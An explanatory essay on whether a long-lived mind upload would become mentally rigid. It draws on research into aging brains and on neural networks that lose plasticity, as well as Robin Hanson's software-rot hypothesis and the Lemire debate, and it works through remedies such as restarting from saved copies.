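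Age may make established habits harder to drop. *Prediction in the Aging Brain*, a review, reports that older adults rely more on what they already know and have trouble unlearning recent associations that no longer apply. This difficulty is at least partly separate from slower processing and weaker working memory. Yet older people keep revising some of their oldest knowledge. *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change* reports that adults keep updating the meanings of words as the language changes.

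### Artificial networks that stop learning

Artificial neural networks have no tissue to damage and no expectation of death, so researchers can use them to study the effects of learning alone. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn as they keep learning new tasks.

An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), describes an experiment with thousands of tasks based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In each task a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, then moved on to another pair. The pairs came in random order, so later ones were no harder than earlier ones. The network classified up to 89 per cent of new pictures correctly on early tasks, but only about 77 per cent by the 2,000th. That was roughly as well as a network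 with no hidden layers, which can only compute weighted sums of the raw pixel values.

The researchers found that, as training continued, many units in such networks stopped responding to anything, connection strengths grew large, and the remaining units became more alike. A network starts with small random connections, which give it many different features to build on. Training uses up this variety, and ordinary learning has no way to replace it.

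To replace it, they used a method called continual backpropagation, which tracks how useful each unit is and occasionally gives a few of the least useful ones new random connections. These units start with no influence on the output, so they don't disturb what the network already does. The network then kept learning well for thousands of tasks. Shrinking all the connections a little at each step also helped, but several popular training techniques made the problem worse.

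Researchers have since looked for more exact causes and gentler remedies. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) tackles both problems by making small changes to the useful parts of a network and larger, partly random changes to the rest. Clare Lyle and colleagues argued the same year that several independent mechanisms cause loss of plasticity, so fixing one may leave the others. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) takes a theoretical approach, and the recent work it cites still includes competing explanations.

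Earlier learning left these networks' connections in a state that harmed later learning. Too much knowledge was not the cause, since nothing required the networks to remember earlier tasks, and networks trained in this way usually forget them. This explanation differs from Ramscar's, although both attribute the slowing to experience. It is what we would expect if Hanson is right that systems in general become harder to change as they adapt.

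The comparison with brains is limited. Brains have homeostatic plasticity, which keeps cells responsive, and they keep forming new synapses, which may serve some of the same purpose as fresh random connections. A network's unit can switch off permanently because of the simple formula that determines its output, but nerve cells do not follow that formula. People also meet related problems throughout life, whereas each pair of pictures in the experiments had little to do with the last. A 70-year-old who learns a new card game has clearly kept her plasticity. The experiments establish that a learner can lose its plasticity without any damage, but not that this happens in human brains.

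### Age and scientific discovery

Scientists' careers are a useful place to look for lost flexibility because scientists are rewarded for changing their minds and their work is dated. Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg reported in 2011 that around 1900 most Nobel prizewinners in physics, chemistry and medicine had done their winning work before they were 40. By 2000, this was true of only about a fifth of the physicists. Brain aging cannot have changed enough in a century to explain the difference. Jones and Weinberg link it to longer training and to a shift away from theoretical work, which people tend to do when they are younger.

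A 2016 study by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues also counts against a simple loss of ability. They found that a scientist's most influential paper was equally likely to be any of those she published. Big successes come early in many careers mainly because scientists publish more papers then. But scientists who no longer had good ideas may have left research, which would make the late papers look better.

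Younger scientists do seem more willing to try new ideas. Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya found that biomedical papers by early-career researchers were more likely to make early use of new concepts. The papers most likely to do so had a young first author and a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine usually leads the laboratory. Experience therefore helped with adopting new ideas when a senior scientist worked with a younger one.

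Direct tests have given little support to the physicist Max Planck's much stronger claim, that a new truth in science wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. When David Hull and colleagues studied how British scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution, age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted it. An older scientist might still resist a new theory, because she may find it harder to learn and most of her knowledge belongs to the old one.

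Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested the claim in everyday biomedical research, where revolutions are rare. They identified 452 leading scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61, and compared their subfields with similar ones whose leaders were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, while other scientists published 8 per cent more on average. These additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many came from newcomers to the subfield who drew on different earlier research.

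New ideas did advance after the stars died, but it isn't clear that the stars' stubbornness had held those ideas back. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. A field could become stuck in this way even if its leader were fully open to a better idea, and the study did not measure whether the stars would have changed their minds.

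## Would an upload wear out or get stuck?

Scientists retire and die, and newcomers take over their fields. An upload could keep working as long as somebody paid for the computer, so a project that relied on her would need her to stay flexible for far longer than any human career. Robin Hanson doubts that a human mind could stay flexible that long, even on perfect hardware.

### Hanson's fragility hypothesis

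Hanson hypothesizes that systems that adapt to their circumstances tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt again. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he recalls seeing this tendency in 2012 in human and animal brains, software, product designs, species and single cells.

He explains it with the distinction between architecture and content. An architecture becomes harder to change as it grows and as people fit more content to it. Suppose a shop's computer program identifies every customer by phone number. Over ten years, programmers add billing, deliveries and a loyalty scheme, which all use that number to look customers up. If the owner then wants to let families share a phone, the programmers have to rewrite every part, a change that would have taken an hour in the first week. The program has become hard to change even though none of the additions was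 a mistake and nothing in it has worn out.

Something similar could happen in an undamaged brain. An idea that is easy to replace when someone first learns it becomes harder to replace once thousands of other ideas depend on it. Hanson describes a spectrum from content to architecture, and on his account experience would gradually move a person's central ideas toward architecture.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson applied the hypothesis to a society of uploads, or "ems". He predicted that within a few subjective centuries they could no longer compete with younger ems and would retire to a slower, cheaper speed. The book's introduction puts their most productive age between 50 and a few centuries, compared with 40 to 50 for people today. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he gave them a useful career of perhaps a century. He presents these figures as guesses and has no data for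 them. They are also estimates of when an employer would prefer a younger em, which could happen while the older one was still getting better at her work.

Hanson describes an important exception in a later post on Overcoming Bias. Species that can live in many environments seem to have stayed adaptable over vast stretches of time. If every species became less adaptable as it adapted, life as a whole would have lost its ability to cope with change long ago. He suspects that preserving this adaptability has continually required large sacrifices, and points out that evolution has not done the same to preserve individual organisms, which age and die. Programmers try to slow the decline of software by refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Hanson thinks this rarely stops the decline completely unless the program is small, its environment is stable or the programmers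 put in enormous effort.

### The dispute over Linux and Apache

In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that some of the most heavily modified software is also among the most flexible. Linus Torvalds wrote the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, for PCs with a 386 processor. It later ran much of the internet and became the basis for Android phones. By 2015, more than 14,000 programmers had contributed over 20 million lines of code to it. The name of Apache, then the most important web server software, is a pun on "a patched server".

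Lemire gives much of the credit to modularity. If a phone makes no sound, the fault is probably in the sound driver, which may have only a few thousand lines of code. Modularity helps because it leaves programmers fewer connections to consider. If any of 100 parts can affect any other, there are 4,950 possible connections. If the parts form ten modules of ten, and modules interact only as wholes, there are 45 inside each module and 45 between modules, or 495 in all.

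He accepts that programs suffer from "technical debt" when programmers make quick changes without proper tests or documentation. He compares this to a student who learns just enough to pass an exam and has to go back over the material when she needs it later. But he thinks young software and young brains are just as likely to have this problem.

Lemire also asked for a way to measure "software age". If changes make programs rigid, programs that people modify constantly should become rigid sooner than those they rarely modify, but he believes the opposite happens. He overstated Hanson's view, however, by taking it to mean that a program can survive only a few changes. Hanson had claimed only that changes tend to make programs more rigid.

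Hanson answered about a year later that systems like Linux grow large and old because their core architecture suits a stable problem and does not need to change. When a new problem needs a different architecture, he argued, people mostly have to start again. He thought this was probably why some companies were replacing Oracle's database, which was not designed to run on thousands of servers. Lemire had suggested that programmers often start from scratch because writing code is more fun than reading it, but Hanson thought they started over far too often for that to be the reason.

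A comment on Overcoming Bias distinguishes two problems. An architecture can lose flexibility because people keep adapting it to particular content, or it may never have been flexible enough to meet later needs. Oracle looks like an example of the second, since a fresh copy of its original version would be no better at running on thousands of servers. An upload could likewise wear out or be stuck from the start, and restoring a younger copy would help only if she had worn out.

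Neither side has much evidence. Lemire's examples are programs that survived, so they leave out those that became too rigid to save. Hanson's answer can explain any outcome, since he can attribute it to how well the program's architecture suited the problem. For a fair test, researchers could choose a few hundred projects while they were new, ask outside programmers to make a similar change to each year's version, and record how long it took. Hanson's hypothesis predicts that the time would rise with the number of past changes, even among programs of the same size. Neither man cited such a study, and according to *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), Hanson was still arguing a decade later that large programs inevitably rot.

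It is also unclear how well the comparison with software fits a brain. Lemire thinks the brain is modular, since a stroke can blind someone without stopping her from walking. In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), a mailing-list exchange, Hanson instead compares the brain to tangled old financial programs that survive only in machine-readable form. Rafal Smigrodzki replies that uploads would not be much like today's software and that such analogies are tricky. His caution seems right, because the effects of strokes show that vision and movement are fairly separate but are little evidence of whether a scientist can replace one of her theories without disturbing the rest.

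### What would still make an upload rigid

Tissue damage, accumulated learning and having few years left can all make people less flexible. Tissue damage would be the easiest for an upload to avoid. Some of Hanson's critics on Overcoming Bias thought tissue damage explained the whole human decline. One saw no reason to explain the brain's decline differently from that of muscle and liver cells, which also get worse with age although their tasks never change. The same critic argued that artificial neural networks do not rot, because they can adjust in small steps and still work after each one.

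A defender of the hypothesis replied that networks have some architecture too, so they should eventually have the same trouble. Later experiments on networks that stopped learning support this reply, although refreshing a few little-used units largely prevented the loss. The argument about muscle and liver is good evidence that ageing cells do some of the harm in people, but it doesn't rule out that learning does some too.

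An upload's makers could leave out the processes that damage ageing cells, but they would still copy any damage already in the scanned brain. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later scans to be of younger people, who learn better. The makers would also have to remove the slow changes that harm neurons while keeping those that let neurons learn, and biologists cannot yet always tell the two apart.

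An upload would keep what the person had learned, because preserving that knowledge is much of the point of copying her. If old habits and associations interfere with new ones, they would do so just as much in a computer.

A long future, by contrast, should make an upload more willing to explore. The researcher who gets 10 good results a year could spend a year learning a method that might raise that to 16. With eight years left, she should try it only if it has at least a 24 per cent chance of working. With 60 years left, 3 per cent is enough. But this advantage depends on who pays for the computer. Hanson expects competition to push wages down almost to the cost of running an em, and an em with no savings could not afford a year without results. If he is right about fragility, the researcher would also have only a limited number of useful years, even if she could live much longer.

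### Sixty years in 22 days

Hanson thinks a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, 60 years of experience take

60 × 365.25 / 1,000 ≈ 22 days.

A useful career of 100 years would take 37 days, and one of 300 years would take 110 days. An upload who became rigid after 60 years could therefore be past her best within a month of starting work. Running her more slowly would delay this in calendar time, but she would not get any more thinking done before it happened.

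In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson noted that an em's useful century would pass in about the time the em economy took to double. The world would thus change little during her career, and he writes in his book that typical ems would not need much retraining. But if a researcher trying to improve minds had colleagues who ran as fast as she did, they would produce new theories and tools at what felt to her like the usual rate, and she would have to keep adapting. By Hanson's reasoning, she might wear out sooner than an em with a stable job.

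### Memory, company and monotony

Some people worry that a very old mind would run out of room. Nobody has lived much past 120, so we don't know how much a brain could hold after several centuries of learning. Lemire thinks a large memory need not be slow. He learned the flute nearly forty years before he wrote his article, and doubted that remembering it slowed him down at anything else. A computer can find a name in a sorted list of a million in about 20 steps by ruling out half the remaining names at each step, and doubling the list adds only one more step. Human memory is not a sorted list, though, and similar memories can interfere with one another even when there is plenty of room.

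Forgetting might keep an upload's memory from filling up, but it would also make her knowledge level off. If she forgot 2 per cent of what she knew each year, she would have about 35 years' worth of learning after 60 years, and never more than 50. Her makers could give her an external archive to use as people use books, but she would have to know what to look for. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured forgetting in such an old mind.

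An upload's mental health is just as uncertain. Dourado argues in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy* that people already suffer from living so differently from their Stone Age ancestors. Living without a body would be a much larger change, so he thinks uploads would almost certainly go insane, whatever their makers did to help. He gives figures for depression in rich countries but has no evidence about uploads. People might adapt well to a virtual world that resembled this one, and Hanson imagines ems with comfortable virtual offices, friends and colleagues. Still, Dourado is right that the makers might overlook something a human mind needs.

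Speed could isolate an upload even in a comfortable world. At 1,000 times human speed, a remark that takes an ordinary person one minute would last nearly 17 hours for the upload. If she sent a question and received the answer eight hours later, she would have experienced a wait of 11 months. She would therefore need company at her own speed. Hanson expects whole teams to copy themselves, work and retire together. That would solve the problem, but she could spend a century with the same few people. We can only guess whether that would be pleasant, dull or unbearable.

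### Starting again from a younger copy

The simplest remedy for a worn-out mind is to go back to a saved version. Hanson calculates that ems could afford to save themselves at least every five subjective minutes, and suggests that someone might restart a depressed em from a copy saved before the depression began instead of treating her. But if her work or surroundings caused the depression, the restarted copy might become depressed too.

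Ems could also avoid wear by working in short stints. In Hanson's book, most em work is done by "spurs", copies that do a task for a few hours and then end or retire. A review on the blog Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon who saves a copy of herself after a good night's sleep. The hospital runs that copy until she gets tired, deletes her once she finishes her current operation, and then starts again from the saved copy, which it can do indefinitely without anyone needing more sleep.

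Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but lose the chance to learn from their tasks. If the surgeon finds a better way to close a wound during her third operation, the next copy will use the old way unless the surgeon has written it down. She could become the new saved copy instead, but then her experience would start to build up again. The loss may not matter much for routine operations. A researcher who restarted every morning would make no progress without good notes. She would also have little reason to use her short life to try a new method unless she cared about the copies that came after her.

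Uploads that lived longer between restarts would lose less, but their notes would still miss a lot. In *Fossil Minds*, a post to an online nanotechnology group, Mocsny (1989) observed that many skills exist only in the experts who have them. A scientist may sense that an experiment will fail without being able to explain why, and a younger copy of her would not have that sense. Unlike human generations, uploads could keep the old scientist in storage and wake her for an hour whenever her successor had a question. That would save much of what she never wrote down, though the successor would need to know what to ask and would have to learn from the answer.

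### Forgetting on purpose and restoring plasticity

An upload might prefer to stay herself and remove only what was holding her back. She would have to find the memory responsible, but brains do not store each memory in a separate place. Deleting an outdated theory might also damage the newer ideas she had built on it. Old knowledge can make new learning easier, as it did for the rats whose brains kept an earlier rule distinct from the next one.

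Temporarily blocking a memory in one copy might be safer than erasing it permanently. Suppose an engineer keeps returning to a familiar design. A copy of her who couldn't recall that design might find another, and the engineer, with her memory intact, could then compare the two. However, nobody knows how to block one idea without affecting others.

Making the brain more plastic could help with learning many subjects at once. Mocsny had a hunch that mental rigidity came from cellular damage, because he had become worse at learning languages and could not see how speaking English well would cause that. If so, immortals could stay mentally young by repairing the damage. But knowing one language thoroughly may itself make another harder to learn, so his example is weaker than he thought. An upload could test the idea by raising plasticity in a copy of herself, but she would have to check that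 the copy's new learning did not overwrite what she already knew.

Prevention might work better than either remedy. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, Karl Hallowell suggested that designers who expect changes should keep a simple base version to return to. If they had turned an ordinary car into a racing car and then needed a truck, they would build it from the ordinary car. He also thought a recently changed system might be easier to change again than one that had long stayed the same. If this holds for minds, an upload who moved to a new field every ten years might stay flexible longer than one who never left hers, whereas Hanson's hypothesis suggests that each move would make the next one harder. Comparing two groups of copies who started out identical, one that changed fields and one that didn't, could settle which is right.

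### How long a chain of lives could keep improving

If none of these remedies worked well enough, an upload who wanted to keep improving would have to restart repeatedly and pass on what she had learned. Her lives would then resemble generations of researchers, each studying the work of the last before adding to it.

Suppose a saved copy has 60 useful years and needs the first 10 to learn her field. She spends the other 50 on research, and every 10 years of research add one year to her successor's studies. The second copy therefore needs 15 years of study and has 45 left for research, and each later copy has less time for research than the one before. The last column of the table assumes that each life also shortens the next copy's whole course of study by a tenth.

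| Life | Days since the start, at 1,000 times speed | Years of research, course never shortened | Years of research, course a tenth shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 22 | 50 | 50 |
| 5th | 110 | 33 | 40 |
| 10th | 219 | 19 | 34 |
| 20th | 438 | 7 | 32 |
| Long run | – | 0 | 32 |

If the course never gets shorter, study eventually takes up almost all of each life, and the chain can never do more than 500 years of research in total. If each copy shortens the course by a tenth, research continues indefinitely at about 32 years per life, so restarts would slow improvement but not stop it. After 20 lives, or about 14 months, the first chain would have done 439 years of research and the second 727, as long as neither had to wait for slow experiments.

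People condense knowledge, so students can learn in months what took mathematicians centuries to work out. But scientists' training has grown longer over the past century, which suggests that better teaching has not kept up with the growth of knowledge. Copies of an upload could also divide a field among themselves, as scientists do, but then no single copy would know all of it.

Copying would also greatly reduce the computing needed for study. One upload could take the 10-year course, and thousands of copies of her could start work when she finished. But if experience itself causes rigidity, every copy would start with 10 of her flexible years already used up.

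An edit to the saved copy would not have that drawback. If a researcher discovered a change that made her learn 5 per cent faster, she could test it on the younger version and save the result, and all later copies would start with the benefit. About 16 lives of 60 years fit into one calendar year at 1,000 times human speed. Nobody knows whether even one such edit exists, but if she found one in each life and the gains multiplied, the copy after the sixteenth would learn about 2.2 times as fast as the first.

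Without edits, a restart cannot help with a problem that was always beyond her. If solving it requires holding more in mind at once than she can, her younger copy will fail too. The project would then need a different mind. Hanson already expects something like this, since he thinks new scans of young humans will replace worn-out ems.
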